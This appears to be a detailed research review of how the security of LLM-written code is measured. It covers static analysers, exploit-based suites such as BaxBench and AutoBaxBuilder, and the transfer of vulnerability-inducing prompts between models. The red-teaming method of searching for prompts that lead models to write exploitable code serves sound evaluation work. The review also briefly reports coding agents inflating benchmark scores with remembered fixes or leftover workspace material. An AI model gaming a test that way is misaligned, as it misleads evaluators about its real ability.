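An exploit attacks the running program and returns evidence of harm, such as the contents of a file that the program should have protected. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) argue in *AUTOBAXBUILDER* that testing with exploits produces no false positives. If so, the share of programs that pass is an upper limit on the share that are secure, because a better attack could still break some of the programs that passed.

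The argument depends on the exploit being sound. AutoBaxBuilder accepts an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a patched one. The bigger obstacle for a search is that every new task needs its own exploit and a program complete enough to run.

### Human review

Human reviewers can consider the task, the code and the likely setting together, but they are slow and do not always agree. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Firouzi and Ghafari report a κ of 0.94 for reviewers deciding whether one specific weakness was present.

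Lunghi and colleagues asked more broadly whether the program contained any vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. Two experienced software engineers agreed on only 33 of 50 programs (66%, κ = 0.361). One judged 30 programs secure and the other 17, so they differed mainly in how strict they were. The model judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the engineers agreed with each other. Some of a detector's apparent errors may therefore be cases where experts disagree.

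Small manual reviews are weak evidence that a vulnerability detector is accurate. For *RedCoder*, one PhD student reviewed 20 conversations and agreed with CodeGuru on 18 about whether a vulnerability was present. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 68% to 99%. In at least one conversation, the student and CodeGuru both reported vulnerabilities but listed no CWE numbers in common.

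### What error rates do to a count

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are vulnerable. A detector finds 80% of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

```text
vulnerable programs flagged:  100 × 0.80 =  80
safe programs flagged:        900 × 0.05 =  45
total flagged:                             125
```

So 36% of the flagged programs are safe, and the detector has missed 20 vulnerable ones. The proportion of false alarms is larger for a safer model. If only 20 of the 1,000 programs were vulnerable, the detector would flag 16 of them and 49 safe ones, so three quarters of its reports would be false.

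Those error rates are optimistic. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply that CodeQL wrongly flagged about 11% of secure programs and Semgrep about 31%. If the same rates applied to the first example, CodeQL would flag about 130 programs, nearly 100 of them safe, and Semgrep would flag about 335, about 280 of them safe.

With a fixed suite, someone who knows the error rates can at least correct the total. Let q be the share of programs flagged, r the share of vulnerable programs that the detector finds, and f the share of safe programs that it flags. The true share of vulnerable programs is then

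(q − f) / (r − f) = (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10.

This recovers the 100 vulnerable programs as a total, but it doesn't identify which of the 125 reports are false.

### Why a search collects the detector's mistakes

A search keeps individual prompts based on whether the detector flagged their outputs. In the example, 45 of the 125 flagged programs would be safe. If the search used the prompts for all 125 as seeds, more than a third of its next round would explore variations on prompts that had produced safe code.

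Testing each prompt several times often won't correct for static analysis's false alarms, because they usually aren't random. If the task requires something that a rule forbids, the analyser will flag nearly every output, and the prompt will look extremely dangerous.

Suppose prompt A leads to a real flaw 30% of the time. Prompt B asks for a server that has to listen on 0.0.0.0, and it leads to safe code that Semgrep always flags. SecureForge's rule would always accept a move from A to B but would accept a move back only 30% of the time. A walk limited to these two prompts would spend about 77% of its steps at B, where it would find no real flaws.

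RiskyPy, for example, contains only tasks that a small model could solve and for which an analyser (Bandit or Semgrep) flagged a stronger model's solution. When Lunghi and colleagues tested three other models on these tasks, the model judge rated between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs safe. Collecting whatever an analyser flags can be expected to produce this kind of result, though the selection may not be the only reason and the judge makes mistakes too.

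False negatives are harder to notice than false positives. If no rule covers a weakness, every prompt that leads to it gets an estimated failure probability near zero, and the search moves to other prompts. A fixed suite can miss the same flaw, but its tasks remain, so a later team can check the outputs with a better detector. If a search saves only the outputs it flagged as vulnerable, the ones it missed can't be rechecked.

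The same problem affects attempts to make code safer. Lunghi and colleagues used four methods that let a model revise its RiskyPy programs in response to analyser alerts. All 12 combinations of method and model produced significantly more working programs without alerts, but by the model judge's assessment, only two produced significantly more programs that were both working and secure. SecureForge's tuned system prompts reduced vulnerabilities by up to 48%, but Semgrep was used both to guide the tuning and to measure the result, so the real improvement may be smaller.

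### Short outputs and repeatable checks

CodeLMSec acknowledges that static analysis is only approximate. It defends using it mainly because the generated programs contain only a few functions, which should reduce mistakes, and because CodeQL makes the check objective and easy to repeat.

Short programs give an analyser fewer paths to trace, but they can also leave out the information needed to judge whether the code is vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari found high error rates on answers to similarly small benchmark tasks.

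One advantage of CodeQL is repeatability, since another team can run the same version and get the same verdicts, but they will also get the same mistakes. The verdicts are "objective" only in the sense that rules determine them rather than a reviewer's opinion. Different rules can give different answers, as *LLM-CSEC* found when it ran CodeQL and another analyser, Snyk Code, on the same sets of generated C and C++ code.

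Using the same detector for every model reduces the effect of its mistakes on the comparison only if every model triggers them equally often. On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged 90% of DeepSeek's working programs, compared with 77% for the larger Qwen model and 75% for the smaller one. By that measure, DeepSeek was the least secure. It ranked as the most secure under the model judge, which rated 46% of its working programs insecure, compared with 58% and 57% for the Qwen models.

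### The January 2026 audit

A detector can also pass a program that is secure only because it doesn't work. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues looked for this problem in three methods meant to make models write safer code (*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, 2026). SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, and SafeCoder trains it on examples of secure code. PromSec has GPT-3.5 keep rewriting a program until an analyser finds no weaknesses.

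The team tested them on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with unit tests for both function and security. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they requested ten outputs for each of 67 completion tasks. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o assessed the code separately, and the team ran the unit tests. The table gives percentages of all expected outputs, including those that a model failed to produce:

| Method | Secure: CodeQL | Secure: Bandit | Secure: GPT-4o | Passed unit tests | Did not run correctly |
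|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 46.0 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 37.0 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 80.7 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 60.0 |

One PromSec output crashed because it called a method that the request object did not have, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified it as secure. Another program generated a private key as requested, but in a loose script instead of inside the function that the tests called. Its failure is better evidence that it didn't follow the required format than that the code could not work.

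The abstract says that 37 to 60% of "secure" outputs did not work, but those figures are shares of all expected outputs. The table gives a range for the share among programs that CodeQL passed. For SVEN, CodeQL flagged programs equal to 13.1% of expected outputs. Even if all of those were broken, broken programs equal to another 32.9% of expected outputs must have passed, which is half of the 66.3% that CodeQL called secure. The possible range is 50–69% for SVEN, 44–57% for SafeCoder and 59–61% for PromSec, so the basic finding that many "secure" programs do not work still holds.

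Two other figures need more caution. The claim that analysers overestimate security by "7 to 21 times" comes from dividing CodeQL's pass rate by the unit-test pass rate. But a program can fail those tests without being insecure, so the ratio doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed. The paper also gives "consensus" rates of 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5% for outputs that supposedly passed every check. These are higher than the unit-test pass rates, which is impossible if the unit tests were among the checks.

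The models are also old. The table doesn't include versions without the three methods, so it cannot show how much of the broken code the methods caused.

### Scoring security and correctness together

An output should count as a success only if it passes both the functional and the security tests. The share of outputs that pass both is the secure-and-correct rate, often written sec_pass@1 when each task gets one attempt.

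Lunghi and colleagues' BaxBench results show that scoring security alone can make a drop in secure, working applications look like a clear improvement. When they gave DeepSeek Semgrep's alerts while it was writing code, the share of applications with a successful attack fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. However, the share of working applications also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the secure-and-correct rate fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. DeepSeek had often followed the alert about 0.0.0.0, which made the server unreachable for both users and attackers.

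The joint rate alone does not show why the other outputs failed. Before the alerts, 27% of DeepSeek's applications worked but were open to attack, and 34% did not work. The first group is more dangerous because a developer is more likely to notice a broken program before releasing it. SecureForge makes a similar distinction and reports that just over half of the outputs that Semgrep flagged, or 12.7% of all outputs, still passed the unit tests.

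Scoring code for both security and correctness requires functional tests for every prompt, which is difficult when a search generates thousands of prompts. SecureForge has a model write the tests and shows them to the coding model, so that a program doesn't fail merely because a function has the wrong name. The Stanford team checked 50 of the tests by hand and does not claim that they are exhaustive, so a program can pass them and still do only part of what the prompt asks.

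## Generated tests compared with hand-written scenario suites

A generated test suite can differ from a hand-written one in its prompts, in the checks it applies to the code, or in both. The clearest comparisons change only the prompts or only the checks. *CodeLMSec Benchmark* compares two sets of prompts, using CodeQL as the detector for both. Von Arx and colleagues at ETH Zurich had a language model write new tests for the tasks in an expert-written suite, and then had it invent new tasks too.

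### Seed openings and generated prompts

As a baseline for FS-Code, the team skipped the step in which a model writes new prompts and instead had the models complete the harmless opening lines of the seed examples. The baseline had as many completions as FS-Code, but from far fewer prompts. With four openings for a weakness, 125 completions come to about 31 per opening, compared with five per generated prompt.

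| Model and language | Vulnerable programs, seed openings | Vulnerable programs, generated prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Python | 47 | 501 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT, C | 24 | 232 | 9.7 |
| CodeGen, Python | 59 | 124 | 2.1 |
| CodeGen, C | 32 | 140 | 4.4 |

The seed openings also missed some types of weakness in Python. ChatGPT's completions of them contained no SQL injection or log injection, while the generated prompts led to both. CodeGen's contained no command injection, log injection, open redirects or code injection, and the generated prompts led to all of these except code injection. The paper's text lists cross-site scripting among the types the seed openings missed for CodeGen, but its table shows 21 cases of it, so the text probably should say command injection instead.

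The baseline found slightly more vulnerabilities than the generated prompts in two categories. It found eight cases of unsafe deserialization in CodeGen's Python code, compared with four for the generated prompts, and 11 null-pointer errors in CodeGen's C code, compared with 10. These differences are small enough to be chance.

The seed openings are a reasonable substitute for a small hand-written suite because people wrote them, and four for each weakness is close to the three that Pearce and colleagues prepared for Copilot. But nobody designed them as a test, and a suite that an expert built to cover different situations might have done better.

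### Variety or a higher failure rate?

The number of vulnerable programs depends on how many different programs the model wrote and what share of them were vulnerable. CodeLMSec removed duplicates before counting but did not report how many programs the baseline had left. If ChatGPT wrote 1,250 different Python programs from the seed openings, 47 vulnerable ones would be less than 4%. If it wrote only 120, 47 would be 39%, about the same rate as with the generated prompts. The tenfold gap could therefore come entirely from the generated prompts producing a greater variety of programs.

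Some of the difference between generated prompts and seed openings almost certainly comes from removing duplicates. A model that completes the same short opening 31 times, at a moderate temperature, will repeat itself. ChatGPT also produced fewer vulnerable programs than CodeGen from the same seed openings, although it produced four times as many in Python from generated prompts. This would make sense if ChatGPT's answers were more uniform and more of them were removed as duplicates. Another explanation is that ChatGPT wrote itself better prompts than CodeGen did.

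A temperature experiment with CodeGen also suggests that new prompts matter more than further attempts at the old ones. Raising or lowering the temperature for writing prompts had a large effect on the number of vulnerable programs, but changing it for completing those prompts made little difference. OS-Prompt, which shows the model only one opening, also found 354 vulnerable Python programs from ChatGPT, so new openings alone are enough for most of the gain over the baseline.

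Programs that differ only by a variable name can still count as distinct. To check for this in a larger run, the team removed any program more than 80% similar to another by a text-matching score. For some weaknesses, the number of vulnerable programs still grew almost in proportion to the number of samples. But text matching can't detect when two programs contain the same mistake in different settings, so the number of separate mistakes is probably much lower than the number of programs.

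Variety is useful to a tester, but the gap does not show that a generated prompt is ten times as likely to fail. To show that, the team would have had to report the flagged share for each set of prompts before removing duplicates.

### BaxBench

CodeQL's mistakes affect both sides of that comparison. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses exploits instead. Models write a complete backend, the server side of a web application, for each of 28 scenarios, such as file search or image sharing. They write each one in 14 frameworks across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks.

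The prompt for a scenario describes the service and lists its endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests, and the data each one expects and returns. The tester runs the finished program in an isolated container and sends it requests, first to check that it responds correctly and then to attack it with exploits. Because the functional tests and exploits both work through the endpoints, the same tests work for all 14 frameworks.

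The exploits can also inspect the server's files, database and memory use. To test for path traversal, for example, an exploit can plant a file containing a random string where visitors should not be able to reach it. If a request returns the string, the attack has succeeded, and nobody has to interpret the result.

In the first published results, OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate of working programs, at 62%. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Security experts wrote all the tests and exploits, which took roughly three hours per scenario and limits how quickly the suite can grow. A public suite also loses value if its tasks end up in training data.

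### How AutoBaxBuilder writes a task

AutoBaxBuilder, the ETH Zurich system, automates this work. One language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, manages the process and writes the tests. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder) write reference programs for trying out the tests.

```text
1. propose a scenario that differs from the existing ones
   write its specification
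   have four models write reference programs
2. write a functional test for each requirement
   repair the programs, without seeing the tests
   repair the tests or the programs, using a joint verdict
   discard the scenario if no program passes every test
3. list weaknesses that a program for this scenario could have
   for each weakness:
       write an exploit and run it on a reference program
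       make a second version of the program, with the
           weakness removed or added
       keep the exploit if it succeeds on the vulnerable
           version and fails on the repaired one
```

When a functional test fails in step 2, either the test or the program could be wrong. If GPT-5 were given the test while repairing a program, it might fit the program to a faulty test, so at first it is given only the program and its error log. Later it assesses every pair of test and program against the specification and combines the assessments before changing anything. A test that all four programs fail is more likely to be faulty than one that a single program fails.

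Step 3 has a similar safeguard. GPT-5 writes the second version of the program from a plain description of the weakness, without seeing how the exploit works. The second version must also pass the functional tests, so the model can't pass off a broken program as a repaired one. If the exploit gives the wrong result on either version, the model revises the exploit and tries again with another reference program, up to five times.

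In one case that the team describes in full, GPT-5 proposed a service that takes a label, a value and a colour and returns a small badge as an SVG image. Its first functional test compared the badge with an exact expected text. The four programs wrote the same image with its attributes in different orders, so GPT-5 loosened the test to check the badge's properties instead. It then proposed two kinds of exploit. One inserted code into the SVG that could run in a visitor's browser, and it passed the check after several revisions. The other tried to exhaust the server's memory, and the system discarded it after five failed revisions.

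The rule catches exploits that always or never report a vulnerability, but GPT-5 also labels which version is vulnerable. If it labels harmless behaviour as a flaw, it will remove that behaviour from the "repaired" version, and an exploit that detects no real flaw will pass. Something like this happened with memory exhaustion. Many of the generated exploits sent a flood of requests and reported a vulnerability if memory use rose, as it would on any busy server. The team found the expert-written exploits for memory exhaustion unreliable too, and excluded it from the main results for both suites.

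### The same scenarios with generated tests

To compare generated tests with expert ones, von Arx and colleagues ran steps 2 and 3 on the 28 BaxBench scenarios. They then judged the same model-written programs with both sets of tests.

The generated and expert-written functional tests gave the same result for 80.9% of programs. The researchers examined the four scenarios where the results differed most and found faults in the expert tests in all four. For a service that handles mailing-list unsubscribe requests, the expert tests sent emails with stray line breaks that violated the email standard, so programs that followed the standard rejected them. For a service that turns images into an animation, the expert tests read a duration in milliseconds as seconds and failed nearly every program that had set it correctly.

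The other two scenarios had unclear specifications. The first did not specify whether to return a profile page as text or as a file. The second, for a login service, ended with a line that technically required users to log in before they could register. A human tester would have known what the author meant, but the generated test enforced the line as written, and only three programs passed.

The security verdicts differed more. The generated exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as the expert ones. In six scenarios, they covered types of weakness that the experts had not tested. For example, both suites checked whether the file-search service would let a visitor read files outside its folder, but GPT-5 also found that some programs passed the search text to a command-line tool, and wrote an exploit that used this to run its own command on the server.

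In another 11 scenarios, the generated exploits tested for the same weakness more thoroughly. For the image-sharing service, the experts uploaded one malicious web page in place of a picture. The generated exploit added two SVG files containing code, one of them disguised as a PNG.

One author read all 71 generated exploits and found one unsound. This suggests that most of the additional flags are real, although someone who helped build the system is not a neutral judge.

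Among 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the expert exploits still found vulnerabilities in 164 where the generated exploits found none. The most common reason was passwords stored as plain text. The experts checked the database for them, which GPT-5 never suggested doing. An attacker who stole the database would have every user's password, but ordinary requests to the server would not reveal the problem.

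GPT-5 had never considered the weakness in only 9% of the 164 cases. In 74%, it had written an exploit and then discarded it because the exploit did not reliably separate vulnerable from repaired programs. The acceptance rule therefore keeps the rate of false alarms low partly by rejecting tests for real flaws. Giving the model more than five attempts might recover some of these tests, although the team found that longer runs usually became repetitive.

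The stricter exploits lowered scores, but not equally. The team ran two models on BaxBench, first with a single answer to a prompt that included a general security reminder and then as coding agents that could run and test their own work:

| Model | Working, expert tests | Secure and working, expert tests | Working, generated tests | Secure and working, generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, single answer | 80% | 70% | 78% | 54% |
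| GPT-5, single answer | 57% | 52% | 62% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agent | 81% | 54% | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5, agent | 74% | 59% | 75% | 57% |

Claude's lead over GPT-5 for single answers shrank from 18 points with the expert tests to six with the generated ones. This could be a sign of bias, since GPT-5 wrote the generated tests, but part of the change arose because more of GPT-5's programs passed the generated functional tests than passed the expert ones. Among working programs, the secure share fell from 91% to 77% for GPT-5 and from 88% to 69% for Claude. Claude's drop was five points larger, compared with the 12-point change in its overall lead. Both sets of tests put GPT-5 ahead when the models worked as agents.

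### Harder tasks and stricter tests

The team then ran the whole system to create AutoBaxBench, a suite of 40 new scenarios. Ten have one endpoint, 20 have about three and ten have about five. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with a secure-and-correct rate of 36%, compared with 60% on BaxBench. Both the tasks and the tests changed, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the new tasks are much harder.

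The paper's appendix makes it possible to separate the two, because it includes Claude's score on the old scenarios with the generated tests:

| Scenarios | Tests | Working | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench (28) | Expert | 81% | 60% |
| BaxBench (28) | Generated | 81% | 44% |
| AutoBaxBench, all (40) | Generated | 83% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy (10) | Generated | 81% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium (20) | Generated | 84% | 40% |
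| AutoBaxBench, hard (10) | Generated | 83% | 25% |

The stricter tests account for 16 points of the 24-point drop from 60% to 36%, and the new scenarios account for the other eight. Results on the medium scenarios, which the team designed to match BaxBench in complexity, are only four points lower than on the old ones when both are scored with the generated tests.

The labels "easy" and "hard" refer to the number of endpoints and don't predict Claude's performance well. About the same share of its programs worked in all three groups, and it wrote secure code slightly less often for the easy scenarios than for the medium ones. There were ten easy scenarios, so one or two awkward ones could account for that difference.

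Almost all working programs failed certain tests. In one new scenario, a service for running polls, all 89 working programs failed the test for cross-site scripting. In two of the BaxBench scenarios, more than 95% of working programs failed a generated test for improper input validation, the most commonly flagged weakness. Such a result could mean that all current models overlook the same problem, or that the test checks for something that isn't in the specification. Either way, such a test lowers all the scores and does little to distinguish between models. By contrast, very few programs were vulnerable to SQL injection.

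Four reviewers, three of them authors, examined 12 scenarios, half of them from AutoBaxBench. They rated the exploits sound in 97% of their judgements. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that removing unsound exploits could raise a model's score by at most about 3%, because a program has to withstand every exploit for its scenario, and scenarios have between two and three exploits on average. If 3% of exploits are unsound and each is in a different scenario, they could affect about 8% of tasks.

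The reviewers were less sure how much the exploits would miss. They rated 71% of the exploits as likely to catch most forms of the weakness, but all the reviewers agreed in only 23% of cases.

The team estimates that a person needs 15 minutes to check a generated scenario and three hours to write one by hand, so generating 40 scenarios reduces the human work from 120 hours to ten. Each scenario also took about two hours of computing and cost $3.90 in model fees, or less than $160 for all 40. But the expert review covered only six of the new scenarios, so the quality of most of the suite depends on the system's own checks.

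### Possible bias towards the models that built the suite

A model that writes tests might favour programs like its own, for instance by testing only for flaws that its own code avoids. To check for this bias, the team built another 40 scenarios with a different set of models. Gemini 3 Pro managed the process and wrote the reference programs together with Llama 3.3, Codestral and Grok 4.

The two suites ranked models in nearly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.93 for working programs and 0.91 for secure and working ones. High values are easier to reach here because the models ranged from small ones that rarely produced a working backend to the best of late 2025, and any reasonable test would put those in roughly the right order.

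The team also tested more directly whether models had an advantage on a suite they had helped to build. They took six models that had helped to build neither suite and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on one suite from its score on the other, allowing for one suite being harder overall. Models that had helped to build a suite did not score consistently better on it than the line predicted. With six models to fit the line and four builders for each suite, the test would reveal a strong bias but could miss one of a few points.

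The team also rebuilt the tests for BaxBench with reference programs in JavaScript and in Go instead of Python. The ranking was mostly stable. Claude 4.5 Sonnet led Gemini 3 Pro by one point with the Python version and by two with the JavaScript version, but Gemini led by four with the Go version. Generated tests can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but a gap of a few points between two leading models could depend on how the tests were built.

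### Scores in 2026

The AutoBaxBench paper appeared in 2026, but the newest models it tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, are from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored around 28%. These scores don't measure how the frontier models of 2026 perform, since all of them came out later.

BaxBench has more recent results, mostly from studies of ways to make code safer. In October 2026, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reported a run of all 28 scenarios in one Python framework. Without security instructions, 26 programs worked and 17 of those also withstood the exploits, a secure-and-correct rate of 61%. With only 28 programs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 76%, so this is no evidence of progress since Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 60%. When the model received security requirements, the number of working programs fell to 21, of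 which 18 were secure. The secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 86%, but the model produced only one more program that was both working and secure.

In the earlier experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a 2026 model, scored 38.9% on BaxBench. *SecPI* (April 2026) also found low scores, even for models with extra security training, and attributed them to the format, since that training had used small, self-contained problems rather than whole backends. The versions' ranking was still consistent with their ranking on CWEval, another hand-written suite. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (June 2026) used BaxBench to check that a method developed on single functions also worked on complete projects, and reported its clearest gains in Go.

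Endor Labs, which sells security software, tests newer commercial models on a different suite, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which gives coding agents real-world tasks. In its April 2026 results, the coding tool Cursor with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest security score, 24.0%, although its code worked in 84.9% of tasks. OpenAI's own Codex agent, with the same model, scored 22.4% for security and 62.6% for function. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, has since ranked first on both measures, according to Endor Labs. These percentages cannot be compared with BaxBench's because the tasks and tests differ, but both suites show a wide gap between working code and secure code.

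Remembered answers can inflate such scores. Compagna (2026), writing for Endor Labs in June, described agents that reproduced a project's published security fix from memory, and others that benefited from material left in their workspace. The company now excludes tasks with remembered fixes from the scores but still runs them as traps, to see how an agent arrived at its answer. AutoBaxBuilder's new scenarios have no published fix to remember. AutoBaxBench is now public, so this advantage will fade, but AutoBaxBuilder could generate a new set for a few dollars a task.

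### What hand-written suites still do better

Whoever writes a scenario by hand knows which weakness it is meant to test and why a developer might introduce it, so a failed test is easy to interpret. Failures on generated tests are harder to interpret. Reviewers of AutoBaxBuilder's exploits considered the CWE label correct in only 81% of their judgements, and they often disagreed about whether a scenario was realistic or its specification was clear. Some of CodeLMSec's openings contain no request, so when a model fails on one of them, it may be hard to tell what kind of work the model is bad at.

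Hand-written suites also tend to stay the same for years, so they can be used to track models over time. The security company Veracode has tested more than 100 models, including successive versions, on one set of tasks. The set contains 80 tasks, according to Watson (2025) in *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate*. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53% and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, scored 50%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini reached 72%. The two Sonnet scores can be compared because the tasks did not change. They differ by only two or three tasks, so Sonnet probably did not improve.

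A tester can also keep a generated suite unchanged, but its main advantage is that it can be renewed, and scores from before and after a renewal are not directly comparable. CodeLMSec, for instance, proposed regular updates to its prompts so that developers could not tune models to them. One compromise, based on the ETH Zurich check for bias, is to run several unrelated models on both the old and new suites and use their scores to work out how much harder the new one is.

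Experts also still test for weaknesses that the generators overlook. AutoBaxBench has no tests for log injection or dangerous file uploads, both of which BaxBench covers. It lacks file upload tests because AutoBaxBuilder discourages scenarios that need special handling of file types. Plain-text passwords are a more worrying gap, since GPT-5 identified the weakness but not where to look for it. An expert could easily close this gap by adding a password check to the ready-made functions that AutoBaxBuilder's exploits already use to read the database. The check would only need to be written once, and every later scenario could use it.

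## How found weaknesses carry over to other models and programs

A search finds prompts that lead one model to write vulnerable code. If those prompts also work on other models, a tester can search once and reuse the results as a benchmark. If a model repeats its flaws from one program to the next, the tester can use earlier findings to decide where to look in its later code.

### Testing one model's prompts on another

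The team behind *CodeLMSec Benchmark* took every prompt from their larger run that had led to at least one vulnerable program. After removing duplicates, they had 601 prompts from ChatGPT and 544 from CodeGen. Both models then completed each prompt five times, and CodeQL checked the results:

| Prompts found with | Language | Prompts | Outputs per model | Vulnerable, ChatGPT | Vulnerable, CodeGen |
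|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Python | 410 | 2,050 | 1,659 (81%) | 707 (34%) |
| CodeGen | Python | 309 | 1,545 | 617 (40%) | 466 (30%) |
| ChatGPT | C | 191 | 955 | 840 (88%) | 494 (52%) |
| CodeGen | C | 235 | 1,175 | 578 (49%) | 650 (55%) |

Every set of prompts worked on the other model at least a third of the time. This is a share of all outputs, five per prompt, whereas the team's earlier counts left out duplicate programs.

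In three of the four cases, prompts led to vulnerable code most often from the model that produced them. This is expected, because the team kept only prompts that had already led that model to write vulnerable code. The exception is CodeGen's Python prompts, which led to vulnerable code more often from ChatGPT (40%) than from CodeGen (30%). ChatGPT wrote vulnerable code more often than CodeGen on both Python sets, so its higher count in the original search was not just a result of generating more effective prompts.

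The paper concludes that ChatGPT's prompts mostly lead CodeGen to produce a larger share of vulnerable code than CodeGen's own prompts do. This is true for Python (34% vs. 30%) but not for C (52% vs. 55%). Both differences could be due to chance, because five answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

CodeGen produced no code injection in the original search because of the prompts used there. When given ChatGPT's prompts, it wrote 38 programs with code injection. Prompts also carried over in the other direction, as CodeGen's prompts led to 33 cases of log injection from CodeGen and 80 from ChatGPT. A tester who finds no cases of a weakness should therefore try another model's prompts before concluding that the model is safe.

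The experiment lacks a useful control, which is to test the second model on prompts where the first model never failed. If the second model failed on those almost as often, the transfer would come from the subject of the prompts, such as displaying a visitor's text on a web page, and selecting prompts where the first model failed would have added little.

### Transfer between newer models

In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether weaknesses found in one model carried over to others, using GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They took 33 tasks that all four models had solved securely and added requirements that led one model to write vulnerable code. They then gave the altered tasks to the other models. A task counted as a transfer if at least one of the altered versions that had worked on the first model also worked on the second.

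Transfer rates depended on the kind of requirement. Requests for an extra feature, such as partial matching in a search, usually transferred at rates of 25–45%, with a high of 61% from Gemini to GPT-5.2. Requests for qualities such as simpler code transferred much less often, and those found on DeepSeek worked on the other models only 5–16% of the time.

Requirements that openly traded security for flexibility transferred best, at rates over 87% from DeepSeek to every other model. One of them asked for a feature that let certain users put their own logic into a database query. A model that writes such a feature is following the request, so this result is weak evidence about accidental flaws.

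The rates for the first two kinds of requirement are lower than most of those for ChatGPT and CodeGen, partly because of how Li and colleagues selected tasks. They excluded any task that one of the models had failed from the start, and those are the tasks a search collects. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) reports much higher transfer, 65–82% from open models to commercial ones, but it used adversarial wording and older GPT models.

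### Turning found prompts into a benchmark

Because the prompts transferred, the CodeLMSec team used the same method to build a fixed benchmark. For each of the 14 combinations of weakness and language, they had GPT-4 and Code Llama 34B write 25 prompts each, then kept 20 of the 50. The benchmark contains 200 Python prompts and 80 C prompts. A prompt written by GPT-4 qualified if at least one of GPT-4's five outputs for it was vulnerable. The team presumably tested Code Llama's prompts on Code Llama in the same way.

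Five other models then completed the prompts, with five outputs each. The table gives the number of vulnerable programs out of 1,000 in Python and 400 in C:

| Model | Python, all weaknesses | Python, targeted weaknesses only | C, all weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 544 | 520 | 203 |
| ChatGPT | 567 | 486 | 256 |
| Code Llama 13B | 588 | 509 | 252 |
| StarCoder 7B | 622 | 492 | 283 |
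| WizardCoder 15B | 747 | 424 | 260 |

WizardCoder has the most vulnerable Python programs overall and CodeGen the fewest, but they swap places when only the ten weaknesses that the prompts targeted are counted. The difference comes from 323 WizardCoder programs that CodeQL flagged for other weaknesses. A single recurring flaw, such as leaving a web framework's debugging mode on, could account for many of them. Some of the 323 may also contain a targeted weakness, because the columns in the full results add up to the totals, so each program is apparently counted under only one weakness.

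Apart from WizardCoder's high total, the differences in Python are small. At the benchmark's low temperature, the five outputs for a prompt are often similar, so the 1,000 programs are closer to 200 independent tests. With 200 tests, the margin of error for each rate is about seven percentage points. The order of ChatGPT and Code Llama reverses if only the first output for each prompt is counted, with 118 vulnerable programs for ChatGPT and 115 for Code Llama.

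CodeGen's overall result was good, but it was much worse than ChatGPT at writing working code. It solved 29.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of programming ability, while ChatGPT solved 73.2%. The team recommends considering both kinds of score when choosing a model.

They also suggest Code Llama for database work, because only one of its programs contained an SQL injection vulnerability, compared with 33 of CodeGen's. But this result comes from only 20 prompts aimed at SQL injection. In Python, Code Llama also produced the most path traversal vulnerabilities of the five models, so a developer whose program handles both databases and files would gain little from the advice.

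### How the choice of prompts affects the ranking

Testing models only on prompts that one of them failed can make another model look safer than it is. Suppose models A and B each fail on 30 of 100 prompts, with ten failures in common. If a tester keeps only the 30 prompts that A failed, B will fail on just ten of them. B then appears to fail a third as often as A, although they failed equally often on the full set.

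In the transfer experiment's C results, which model looked more secure depended on whose failures the tester had collected. CodeGen produced vulnerable code more often than ChatGPT on CodeGen's prompts (55% against 49%), but less often on ChatGPT's prompts (52% against 88%).

The benchmark reduces this problem by leaving GPT-4 and Code Llama 34B, which wrote the prompts, out of the ranking. But the ranking still includes ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as GPT-4, and Code Llama 13B, a smaller version of Code Llama 34B. Related models may share weaknesses, so these two may have faced a harder test than the other three. Neither did unusually badly, but they might have done better on prompts from unrelated models. The team could have checked this by building a second set of prompts with other models and comparing the rankings, as the AutoBaxBuilder team later did for its tests.

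### Published prompts and training data

Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to test. Developers collect large amounts of code from public websites, and that code may include a copy of the benchmark, perhaps with corrected answers. A developer could also deliberately train a model on the prompts. CodeLMSec's proposed updates were meant to prevent both.

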